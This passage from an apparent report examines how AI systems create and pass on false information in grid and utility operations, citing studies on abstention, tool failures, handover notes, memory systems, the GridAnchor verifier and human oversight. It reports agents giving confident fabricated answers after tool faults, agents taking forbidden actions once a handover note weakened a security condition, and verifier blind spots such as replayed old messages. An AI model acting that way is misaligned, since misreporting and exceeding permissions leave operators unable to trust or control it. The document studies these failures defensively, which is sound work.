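p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. An answer that is 95% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it is worth giving. At 90% the expected score is 0, and at 80% it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. A model that answers 100 questions and gets 80 right would score −100, while one that answered "I don't know" every time would score 0. The right value of t depends on how much harm a false statement does compared with a missing one.

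### Would penalties work?

The fourth premise has the least direct evidence. Developers care about benchmark scores, but nobody has shown how much of the guessing in current models comes from that. Some evidence suggests that rewards matter. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that giving models a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training led to significantly fewer wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

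The 2026 paper tested stated penalties on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined more questions as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough, and all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points. The researchers also tried a precaution in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, it raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55.

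Moon's results are more discouraging, though they come from open models much weaker than those four. He tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average share of questions declined from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one point, and in the wrong direction. The wording affected how often the models declined far more than the stakes did, so the 91% alone could be mistaken for a sign of caution.

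Training one of these models, OLMo 3 7B, to follow the threshold helped only partly. After training at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, it answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but more than 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words". Control room software may well contain a similar instruction, because operators want short messages. Moon also cites more promising work in which developers trained a separate model for each fixed penalty, which might suit a utility whose stakes rarely change.

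*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the threshold is only meaningful if the model's confidence is calibrated. A model that is 95% confident in answers that are right 70% of the time will answer at t = 0.9 and lose points on average, even if it follows the rule perfectly. The paper also notes that benchmarks contain wrong answer keys, which can penalise a model for rightly declining a flawed question, and that some benchmarks already treat abstention separately.

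Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a threshold, and that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers and the size of an error. An operator could find "probably stable, but the last reading is two hours old" more useful than any of the three.

### PS-HalluBench

Most of these tests use trivia, but Chowdhury, Rahman and Li (2026) wrote 200 questions about power systems, 40 in each of five categories, for *PS-HalluBench*. They gave the questions to ten language models, which had no tools and were not encouraged to abstain. Two of the researchers graded all 2,000 answers without knowing which model had written them, and initially agreed on 97.85%.

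| Category | Correct, all ten models | Correct, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical calculation | 31.00% | 60.0% |
| Network layout | 30.00% | 70.0% |
| Breaches of operating limits | 21.75% | 62.5% |
| False premises | 55.25% | 87.5% |
| Sufficient or insufficient information | 58.75% | 87.5% |
| Overall | 39.35% | 73.5% |

The last category tests abstention. In one question, the model must say which way active power flows along a line, given only that the voltages at its two ends are 1.00 and 1.01 times the nominal value. On a line without losses, the direction depends on the voltage angles, so the question can't be answered without them, even though it looks complete. The models handled 41.43% of the 21 unanswerable questions correctly, against 77.89% of the 19 answerable ones. The sample is small, but the choice of questions can't explain a gap this large.

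One question in the false-premise category says that a line is out of service and that an unreliable report suggests a bus has lost its connection to the grid, then asks how much temporary generation the bus needs. A model that accepts the report will calculate generation for a bus that may still have power. The models correctly answered 54.69% of the 32 questions with invalid premises and 57.50% of the 8 with valid premises.

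The overall figure of 39.35% should be read with caution, partly because more than half of the ten models are small open ones that pull the average down. GPT-5.4 came first in every category, followed overall by GPT-5.1 at 61.0% and Qwen3.5-27B at 55.0%. Chowdhury and colleagues didn't test any of the strongest models of December 2026, which would probably do better. They also deliberately made the questions difficult and counted a wrong calculation as a failure whether or not the model sounded sure of it.

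GPT-5.4 then got help from a solver, a program that calculates voltages and losses from the physics. In 40 new problems, the model had to choose where to connect small generators to a local network, and the solver evaluated up to ten of its proposals. The model could submit these proposals all at once or in several rounds, using the results of each round to plan the next.

| Method | Found the best placement | Average shortfall from the best | Median time |
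|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 20% | 9.41% | 147 s |
| With solver, one round | 42.5% | 10.98% | 79 s |
| With solver, two rounds | 55% | 3.81% | 177 s |
| With solver, five rounds | 70% | 2.91% | 445 s |
| Simple rule with solver | 55% | 21.76% | 0.02 s |

The simple rule in the last row uses no language model and ranks locations by their position on the network and the demand beyond them. It found the best placement as often as GPT-5.4 did with two rounds, but when it missed, its errors were much larger. So the solver accounts for a good part of the improvement. The model's use of feedback adds to that improvement but takes several more minutes.

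Verified network data made an even bigger difference. When the researchers supplied the true connections for the 40 layout questions, GPT-5.4's correct answers rose from 28 to 39, and it still got the original 28 right. Most of the original errors were on questions that required the model to recall the layout of a standard test network. A real utility has its own network records and should never rely on a model's memory of them. The data in this experiment were correct, but real records can be wrong. In August 2003, MISO's engineer used a grid model that included a line that was out of service, and a language model given the same record would have started from the same mistake.

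### Missing and contradictory evidence

Explicit permission to decline helps some models much more than others. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species of microbe, with explicit permission to answer "NA". The models still classified the species in 33.6% of replies. The rate was 0.5% for gpt-5-nano and 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct. Gpt-5-nano did slightly better than the full GPT-5, so a bigger model isn't necessarily safer.

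Contradictory evidence is harder for models to handle. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tested models on questions with several channels of evidence that could conflict. When the conflict made the answer impossible to find, people declined to answer about 98% of the time, but no model declined more than 82% of the time. Two of the ten models declined in only 13 to 23% of these cases. The models also declined too often when one good channel remained and people could still work out the answer. An operator using such a model would get false answers when the conflict can't be resolved and needless refusals at other times. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5, is now old, so newer ones may do better.

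Some models detect that information is missing and answer anyway. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, and according to *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), these steps often correctly identify what is missing. The model then invents a default value and bases a confident answer on it. Adding two sentences that tell the model to answer if it can and abstain if it can't markedly changes this behaviour. Any utility could easily try this, though Moon's results suggest testing it on answerable questions as well, in case the model starts declining those too. If the software shows only the final answer, the operator never sees that the model had identified the missing reading.

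All of these methods need some sign that the evidence is weak. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that whether GPT-4o declined to answer depended mainly on its internal confidence, far more than on how hard the question was. Raising that confidence by 0.1 made it about 12 percentage points less likely to decline. A missing reading or a contradiction can lower a model's confidence. A sensor stuck at 5.0 bar produces neither, because its reading is present, plausible and consistent with yesterday's. Asking the model twice wouldn't help, since both answers would rely on the same sensor and would probably agree.

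## How false information passes from one system to the next

A false statement about Zone 7 can spread beyond the model that produced it. A language model can put it in the shift report, and a maintenance planner can use the report to postpone an inspection. A month later, another model may find no recent repairs in the records and conclude that the main is in good condition. Each system can work as designed and still pass the error on, often making it look more certain than it did originally.

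### What a handover leaves out

Statements tend to get shorter as they move between systems. The table shows four things they can lose, with made-up examples.

| Lost item | Before the handover | After it | What the next reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error bound | "4.8 bar, give or take 0.3" | "4.8 bar" | Whether a fall of 0.2 bar means anything |
| Timestamp | "No leak as of 02:10" | "No leak" | Whether the main burst at 03:00 |
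| Source | Two reports that quote one sensor | "Two reports agree" | That there is only one measurement |
| Caveat | "Reopen only after the crew has left" | "Reopening planned, crew on site" | That the crew has to leave first |

Software usually passes on a finished output, such as a number, a search query or a filled-in field. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that this format omits how close the decision was. Suppose one model gives a 51% probability to a valve fault and 49% to a leak, while another gives 99% to a valve fault. Both output "cause: valve fault", so the next program receives the same text from each. The paper calls the result confidence laundering, because a complete, well-formatted record looks more reliable than the guess behind it. In the paper's experiments, passing on a signal of uncertainty reduced overconfidence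 in every downstream model tested.

Passing along a confidence score may not stop false information from spreading, because the score can lose its link to the claim it was given for. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) calls this "structural flattening". For example, a 90% confidence score for a pressure reading could end up attached to the statement "no leak".

A caveat can also stay in the text but lose its effect. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on AI agents, language models that carry out tasks in several steps. In one example, a reviewing agent finds that nobody has given the security approval needed to send a document. The handover note describes the approval as a formality, and the agent that acts on the note asks to send the document.

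When the note kept the condition unchanged, the acting agent never took a forbidden action. A light summary weakened the condition in 25% of cases, but the agent still took no forbidden actions. An ordinary handover note weakened it every time, and the agent took forbidden actions in 54.2% of cases. In a larger set of trials, repeated compression weakened 97.2% of the conditions.

Sun and colleagues then repaired a set of damaged notes. Restoring the full condition cut the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. Telling the acting agent to check for authorization cut it to 1.6% but left the notes unchanged, so the next agent to read them could still make the same mistake. The result is partly built into the experiment, because the acting agent had instructions to trust the note and not to let a caveat alone stop it. Still, the repair is simple enough to copy. An instruction such as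 "Do not energise line 4 until the crew confirms it is clear" should reach the next system word for word.

### When a tool returns a wrong value

AI agents also receive information from their own tools, such as databases and files. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke these tools in 2,100 runs with four models. Depending on the model, 6 to 26% of the runs ended with a confident false answer. In one case, a file returned only half its rows, and the agent reported "total revenue across all rows" as $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750.

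The kind of fault mattered more than the choice of model:

| Fault | Correct answer | Confident false answer | Reported failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or altered data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Access denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

The 38.3% figure is probably too low, because the fault left the data unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred. Kaynar and colleagues also kept the task and the point of failure the same and varied only what the tool returned. Misleading partial data led to false answers in 35.2% of runs, compared with 16.0% when the tool returned a plain message that the data were unavailable. An agent monitoring a pumping station would therefore be less likely to give a false answer if the link were dead than if it delivered half the readings.

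Instructing the agents never to invent a value lowered the rate of false answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall. The instruction did not help when the data was partial, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. The agents hadn't detected that anything was missing, so they did not apply the instruction.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often agents detected tool failures, in 1,920 trials with six models. The agents reported a problem 91.3% of the time when a tool returned an explicit error, but 58.8% of the time when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked, so the 58.8% overstates how well they separated bad values from good ones. The study counted a detection only when the agent wrote something about the problem, so an agent that spotted it silently would count as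 a miss.

The two studies tested reasoning in different ways, so their results can both be true even though they seem to conflict. Kraishan compared different models and found that reasoning models had a fault detection rate 9.3 percentage points lower than ordinary models from the same families. Kaynar and colleagues kept the same models but changed their instructions, and found that false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when they stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning. A utility therefore shouldn't assume that a reasoning model will handle bad data better.

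Most of these models are small or old by December 2026 standards, and newer ones probably do better. But even DeepSeek-V4, which gave the fewest false answers in Kaynar and colleagues' study, did so in 27.2% of runs with partial data.

### Root and propagated errors

When a chain of systems produces a false statement, an engineer has to find which part to fix. A propagated error would disappear if a system's inputs were correct, while a root error starts in that system itself. To tell them apart, the engineer can replace the inputs with true values and run the system again.

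Suppose a pressure sensor in Zone 7 is stuck at 5.0 bar when the true pressure is 3.8, and a model gives a 4% chance of a burst there. An engineer replaces the reading with 3.8. If the estimate rises to 70%, the model was fine and the sensor needs repair. If it stays at 4%, the model itself has a fault. MISO's engineer did something similar in August 2003 by correcting the status of the Stuart–Atlanta line, which allowed the state estimator to solve.

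The test can miss a fault when there are two. If the sensor and the model are both broken, a correct pressure may still produce a wrong estimate, and the engineer might blame only the model. So it is worth testing each part of the chain separately. A language model may also need several runs with each input, since its answers vary by chance. The bigger limitation is that the test requires the true values, which operators don't have during an incident, so it is mainly useful in simulations and in investigations afterwards.

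### GridAnchor

*GridAnchor* (November 2026) applies this test to a simulated power grid. Bahi and Masrur built a chain of three AI agents to run a rural grid with 97 buses, in steps of 15 minutes:

- The forecaster predicts the demand and the available renewable power at every bus.
- The estimator reads the meters and the forecast, and states the voltage at every bus.
- The dispatcher, a small language model, reads both messages. It sets the batteries in six zones and decides how much renewable power to hold back. It also states the highest voltage it expects and the total power it is holding back.

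None of the messages includes an error bound. A statement counts as false if it is off by more than a set tolerance, which for voltage is 1% of the nominal value. Even with no deliberate faults, the dispatcher sent a false message in 0.38% of steps, and the replacement test traced 36.8% of those to forecast errors.

Bahi and Masrur then injected eight types of error, including an invented value, a unit or scale error, a reversed sign, an old message sent again, values swapped between two places, a slow drift, and an explanation that contradicts the action it describes. The downstream agents received the corrupted messages and responded as they normally would.

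Errors in the forecaster and estimator reached the dispatcher's messages, but only 3 of 257 such episodes led to an unsafe action on the grid. Most unsafe actions came from errors in the dispatcher's own messages, which are the last before the equipment. The worst was a unit or scale error that raised the voltage to 1.067 and put seven buses over the limit of 1.05.

However, the figure of 3 in 257 counts only physical consequences. If an operator had been reading the dispatcher's messages to learn the state of the grid, a false message would have misinformed them even if the voltage stayed within its limits.

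### How the verifier works

GridAnchor itself is a verifier that sits between the agents and the grid. It calculates residuals, such as the gap between the voltage the estimator states and the voltage the forecast implies. A neural network turns these into a suspicion score for each statement. The scores have no natural scale, so the verifier converts each one into a conformal p-value:

1. Collect statements known to be correct from a set of calibration days, and score them.
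2. Score the new statement.
3. Count how many of the correct statements scored at least as high.
4. Add one to that count and divide by the number of correct statements plus one.

As a formula, where n is the number of correct statements:

p = (1 + number of correct statements scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

Suppose there are 999 correct statements, and nine of them score at least as high as the new one. Then p = 10/1,000 = 0.01. If the new statement is also correct and comes from similar conditions, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so it would land in the top ten only 1% of the time. An alarm at p ≤ 0.01 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, however good or bad the neural network is, though a poor network would miss more errors. The p-value isn't the probability that the statement is correct, because that probability also depends on how common errors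 are.

Checking many statements at once creates another problem. With 300 statements per step, an alarm at p ≤ 0.05 would raise about 15 false alarms every quarter of an hour. GridAnchor uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position i at which

p-value at position i ≤ q × i / m

It flags every statement up to that position. Here m is the number of statements, and q is the average share of flags allowed to be false, which Bahi and Masrur set at 10%. With 300 statements, a lone suspicious statement is flagged only if its p-value is 0.00033 or less, while ten are flagged together if each has a p-value of 0.0033 or less.

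If the verifier flags something, it replaces the suspect values, reruns the downstream agents and, if necessary, corrects the dispatcher's action. It also identifies the agent where the error began, and was correct in 82.2% of the steps with an injected error.

The false-alarm guarantee worked well when nothing was wrong, with a measured rate of 5.07% against a nominal 5%. But the rate rose to 16.74% among correct statements made in the same step as a false one. On steps with an injected error, 46.8% of flags were false on average, far above the 10% target. An error disturbs the residuals around it, so correct statements nearby no longer resemble those from the calibration days. An operator could therefore trust an alarm more as a sign that something is wrong than as a guide to which number is wrong.

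### What GridAnchor missed

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, GridAnchor caught 81.4% of the false messages. Its overall detection score was 0.846, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.04. A standard autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal messages and flags messages it can't reproduce, scored 0.837, which is too close to tell which is better. A method that compares several copies of each agent scored 0.874 once it had the same error tolerances. GridAnchor was better at checking voltages and actions, which are closely tied to the physics of the grid.

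GridAnchor did worst on old messages, scoring only 0.224 when the corrupted message was an earlier one sent again. An hour-old message was correct an hour ago, so its values still agree with one another and the residuals stay small. GridAnchor also flagged only 26.9% of the forecaster's own errors in demand, because a wrong forecast for one bus hardly affects the meters. A timestamp would expose some old messages with almost no extra effort, provided the sender hadn't attached a new one.

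With GridAnchor, no bus went outside its voltage limits on the 16 test days, while 0.07% of readings were outside the limits without protection. But a conventional bad-data test with the same repair steps reduced that share to 0.0002%, so most of the benefit may come from having any reasonable check and a safe response.

The experiment was a simulation with artificial errors. The dispatcher has 0.83 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model, and Bahi and Masrur warn that a large one may fail differently. The experiment is good evidence that errors can pass through such a chain, but we can infer little from it about how often this would happen on a real grid.

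### Why agreement is weak evidence

Comparing copies of the forecaster worked well on injected errors because the injection corrupted one message and did not affect the copies. The comparison flagged only 19.4% of the forecaster's own errors in predicting demand, since the copies had learned from the same data and made the same mistakes.

Shared data can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose the chance of a burst tonight is 1%, so the odds are 1 to 99. An acoustic sensor then raises an alarm that is 20 times as likely with a burst as without one. The new odds are 20 to 99, so

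chance of a burst = 20 / (20 + 99) ≈ 17%

Now suppose that a monitoring program reports the alarm and a language model repeats it in a summary. An assistant that treats these as two independent signals multiplies the odds by 20 twice:

chance of a burst = 400 / (400 + 99) ≈ 80%

The right answer is still 17%. Once the program has reported the alarm, the summary would repeat it whether or not there was a burst, so the second report shouldn't change the odds. A separate sensor of the same quality, with independent errors, would justify 80%. The assistant can't tell these cases apart unless the reports include the source of their information.

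Models can also share errors without sharing an input. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false claim:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both rates are 10% and the errors are independent, both models accept 1% of false claims. If the correlation is 0.36, both accept 4.2%.

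In tests on 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues found that using models from different developers lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example above, that would reduce false agreement only from 4.2% to 3.3%. When they measured false agreement, it fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' internal activity and rose slightly with another. Choosing more accurate models may therefore help more than choosing unrelated ones.

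Adding more models doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. With k models and an average error correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could raise that to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same quality. Some of the sentences are ambiguous even to people, which may explain part of the gap, though Kohli found that difficulty explained little of it.

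Different AI models can also make similar errors in numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors, which made 30 estimates equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. The average of 30 AI forecasts might therefore look stable and still be wrong, because averaging doesn't remove the errors that models share.

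More accurate models may not stop false information from passing between systems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Two models from different companies gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Random choice would have produced the same wrong answer about a third of the time. High confidence doesn't rule out a shared mistake either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong answer with high confidence, although that comparison covered only 46 questions.

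Agreement still counts for something, since 90.9% is much better than the nine models' usual accuracy of about 68%.

### AI text that comes back as evidence

An AI system's output can become its own input. An assistant's shift report goes into the log, and the next day it searches the log for evidence about Zone 7. If it writes another report from what it finds, the log soon holds several entries based on one reading.

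*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) studied software that gives AI agents a long-term memory by rewriting conversations as short "facts". In a made-up company, someone mentions early in a conversation that Alice is an administrator. She later loses that role, but the correction never reaches the memory. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, stored a confident statement of her promotion, with no sign that it might be out of date. An agent that controlled access then approved 69% of her requests with one product and 75% with the other, including requests she was no longer entitled to make. When the conversation itself included the correction, the agent approved none of the unauthorised requests.

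The agents responded to the wording much more than to the source. They accepted "Alice's clearance is admin" almost equally often whether it had no source, was attributed to a user, or was falsely attributed to the official record. Most were more careful when the claim included "probably", but most treated a claim with "reportedly" like a plain fact. Adding a separate "unverified" label often had little effect. An instruction to distrust the memory made the agents refuse to decide even when the memory was correct.

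Telling the memory software to preserve doubts worked better, cutting wrong approvals based on hearsay from 45% to 10% without making the agents hesitate over well-supported facts. For a maintenance log, this would mean storing "a technician thought valve 12 might be sticking" rather than "valve 12 sticks". Kwon built these scenarios by hand, so the percentages don't measure how often such mistakes happen in practice.

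In a broader test of memory systems, *HaluMem* (2025) similarly found that false entries accumulated as the software extracted and updated memories, and then reached its answers. In medicine, *MedBench v5* (2026) found that missing and delayed evidence affected whether models kept repeating an unsupported claim and reasoning from it more than whether they first made the claim. A telemetry outage could therefore be a bad time to rely on earlier AI summaries, because the readings that might correct them are late or absent.

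The same loop can preserve a deliberate falsehood. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes agents that accept a false claim, store it and publish it where other agents later find it by searching, so the belief can last after whoever planted it has gone. Thapa and colleagues describe a possible case in grid operation, in which someone tampers with a document that an AI assistant uses, an operator under time pressure accepts the resulting advice, and other tools reuse the false information. The error can spread through shared software and data as well as power lines, so a map of the physical grid wouldn't show every route.

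Removing the original document wouldn't remove the copies. The operator would also have to find the summaries, memories and forecasts that had used it, which is much easier if their sources were recorded.

In Kwon's experiments, warning labels did not solve the problem, but the three models tested made every decision correctly when they could check the memory against a staff directory. The directory was accurate by design and didn't depend on the memory. If software had filled it from the same conversations, the directory and the memory would have agreed, and both would have been wrong.

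## Whether human review catches false information

Infrastructure operators often rely on people for the kind of independent check that the staff directory provided in Kwon's experiments. A common argument is that an AI system that only provides information is low risk, because it can't open a valve itself and the person who can will catch its mistakes first. CISA lists detecting and correcting AI errors among the benefits of keeping a human in the loop. *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a factsheet from the Australian government's CISC, tells operators to have a human oversee any decision that uses AI information. It also tells them to avoid relying on AI output for critical systems, so CISC apparently doesn't consider oversight enough by itself.

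The argument has four premises:

1. The person has evidence that doesn't come from the AI system or its inputs.
2. The person has the time and skill to use that evidence.
3. The person notices when a statement needs checking.
4. The person is free to disagree.

Each of the four assumptions sounds reasonable, but review depends on all of them holding at once. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold together only about 66% of the time. About a third of false statements would then reach someone who could not catch them.

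### Evidence from outside the system

Suppose the shift supervisor doubts the statement "Zone 7 is stable" and opens the pressure display. It shows 5.0 bar, because the same stuck sensor feeds both the display and the model. The supervisor has followed the procedure without learning whether the statement is true. A flow meter reading or a report from a crew in the street could reveal the error.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists ways that AI can fail in air traffic control. The AI may lack information that the controller has, in which case the controller can catch the failure. It may also receive incorrect information, which is harder to catch if the controller's own screen shows the same information.

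Most experiments on human review leave this difficulty out. Researchers typically give people wrong AI advice together with correct data about the case, which they can use to spot the error. The results below therefore probably overstate how well people would spot errors when the data are wrong too.

### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting contradictory information. It can lead people to act on a false statement, or to overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it. FirstEnergy's operators made the second mistake in 2003, when they took the lack of alerts from their alarm software as a sign that the grid was fine.

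Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a test of the first mistake. Morey, Rayo and Woods asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to monitor patients remotely and rate their concern about each one from 0 to 10. The screen always showed vital signs and lab results. In some conditions it also showed an AI prediction of an emergency, AI notes on the relevant data, or both.

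Accurate AI predictions improved participants' performance by 50 to 60%. When the predictions were most wrong, performance fell by more than 100% on the researchers' measure, even when the notes shown beside a prediction contradicted or failed to support that prediction. Each prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and the researchers were surprised by how completely it outweighed the notes. Most participants were undergraduates, so experienced nurses might do better.

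Qualified doctors also followed wrong advice in a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

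These averages include the three cases with correct advice. If both groups did equally well on those, wrong advice lowered scores by about 28 points on the other three. The physicians were also free to ignore the AI, which is the fourth premise, yet about 70% in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that also tested decisions made without AI. Correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while incorrect support made people significantly less accurate than they were alone.

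Experience helps reviewers catch false information, but perhaps less than one would hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

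| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

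### When people overrule the software

Other studies have found much less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, as they did in all four studies that found no automation bias. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check. That may well be true of online workers, but it's a less convincing explanation for the radiologists.

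*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in its purest form in about 7% of cases among pathologists. The pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their own first assessment, whether or not the suggestions were right. Time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect an effect. The researchers suspect that time pressure made the errors more severe.

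In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people at the US Military Academy and members of the general public received advice from an AI system. One group followed incorrect advice 9.0% of the time and the other 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The experiment didn't test whether people overlook a problem that the AI fails to mention.

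The order of events may explain part of the difference between studies. The pathologists had formed their own opinion before they considered the AI's suggestion, so they could compare the two. A supervisor who starts a shift by reading an AI summary has no earlier opinion about Zone 7. If so, a utility could improve review by having staff look at the main readings before they open the summary.

A sceptical reviewer will stop some of the software's false statements but will also reject good ones. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying…*, a 2015 study of air traffic controllers, followed up an experiment in which some of the computer's advice was secretly the controller's own earlier solution to the same traffic conflict. Controllers rejected this advice 25% of the time.

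The best evidence that professionals can catch errors comes from their daily work. *Trustworthy AI* (2025) studied UK air traffic controllers, who work safely with their current tools because they know where each one is unreliable and what to do instead. They learn this from their own experience and from colleagues on the same watch. This knowledge is useful only while a tool keeps the same weaknesses, so a software update could suddenly make some of it obsolete.

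The third premise, that people notice when to check, is also weak when a false statement is unsurprising. A preliminary study, *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025), found that air traffic controllers are less likely to seek an explanation when the AI's advice matches their own approach. This is a sensible way to save time, but a sensor stuck at yesterday's normal value produces the statement an operator expects, so the operator may not check it.

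### Alarm fatigue and the base rate

Software can prompt people to check by raising an alarm, but people who receive many false or unimportant alarms become less attentive, a problem called alarm fatigue. CISA warns that AI may generate alarm errors that distract operators and increase their mental load, which can lead to further mistakes.

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if real faults are rare. Suppose that a fault is present in 1 of every 10,000 checks. The detector catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy checks. In a million checks, the average results are:

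| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fault | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

A utility that runs 10,000 checks a day would get about 100 false alarms for every real fault. An operator who dismissed every alarm would be right 99% of the time but would miss every fault the detector found. It's hard to blame the operator entirely, since the habit of dismissing alarms comes from seeing so many false ones.

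Catching more faults would barely help, because even a detector that caught every fault would still be wrong in about 99% of its alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would make about half of the alarms real. A second check of the same quality would have the same effect if its errors were independent of the first one's, because it would confirm about 98 of the 99 real alarms and only 100 of the 9,999 false ones. This is why CISA tells operators to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of real events, rather than looking only at its accuracy.

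### The gun alert in Baltimore County

Public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, connect their security cameras to Omnilert, an AI system that looks for guns. On 20 October 2025, police drew their guns on Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School who had been eating Doritos while he waited for a ride home with friends. Allen told WMAR (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*) that about eight police cars arrived and officers made him kneel and handcuffed him.

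*October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (Baltimore County Public Schools, 2025) gives the times, and *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) also describes the company's own review before the alert.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's staff have reviewed the image, and the company issues an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | The school system's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
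| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Human review worked at the second step. Three people looked at the images, saw no threat and cancelled the alert within two minutes. But police arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation.

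The principal hadn't seen the cancellation, according to The Banner's report on an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education. The principal got the alert as a text message, followed its link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. The cancellation came in a separate text message, which someone looking closely at an image on a phone could easily overlook. The principal noticed it only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking with police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

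Under the school system's protocol, its safety department decides whether to call the police, and principals receive alerts only for awareness. This alert went to fifteen people, five from the schools and ten from the police. Each extra recipient may spot a mistake, but could also act on the alert without the correction. Like the caveats in Sun and colleagues' handover notes, the cancellation didn't stay attached to the claim it corrected. By the time the claim reached the responding officers, it was a report of a person with a weapon.

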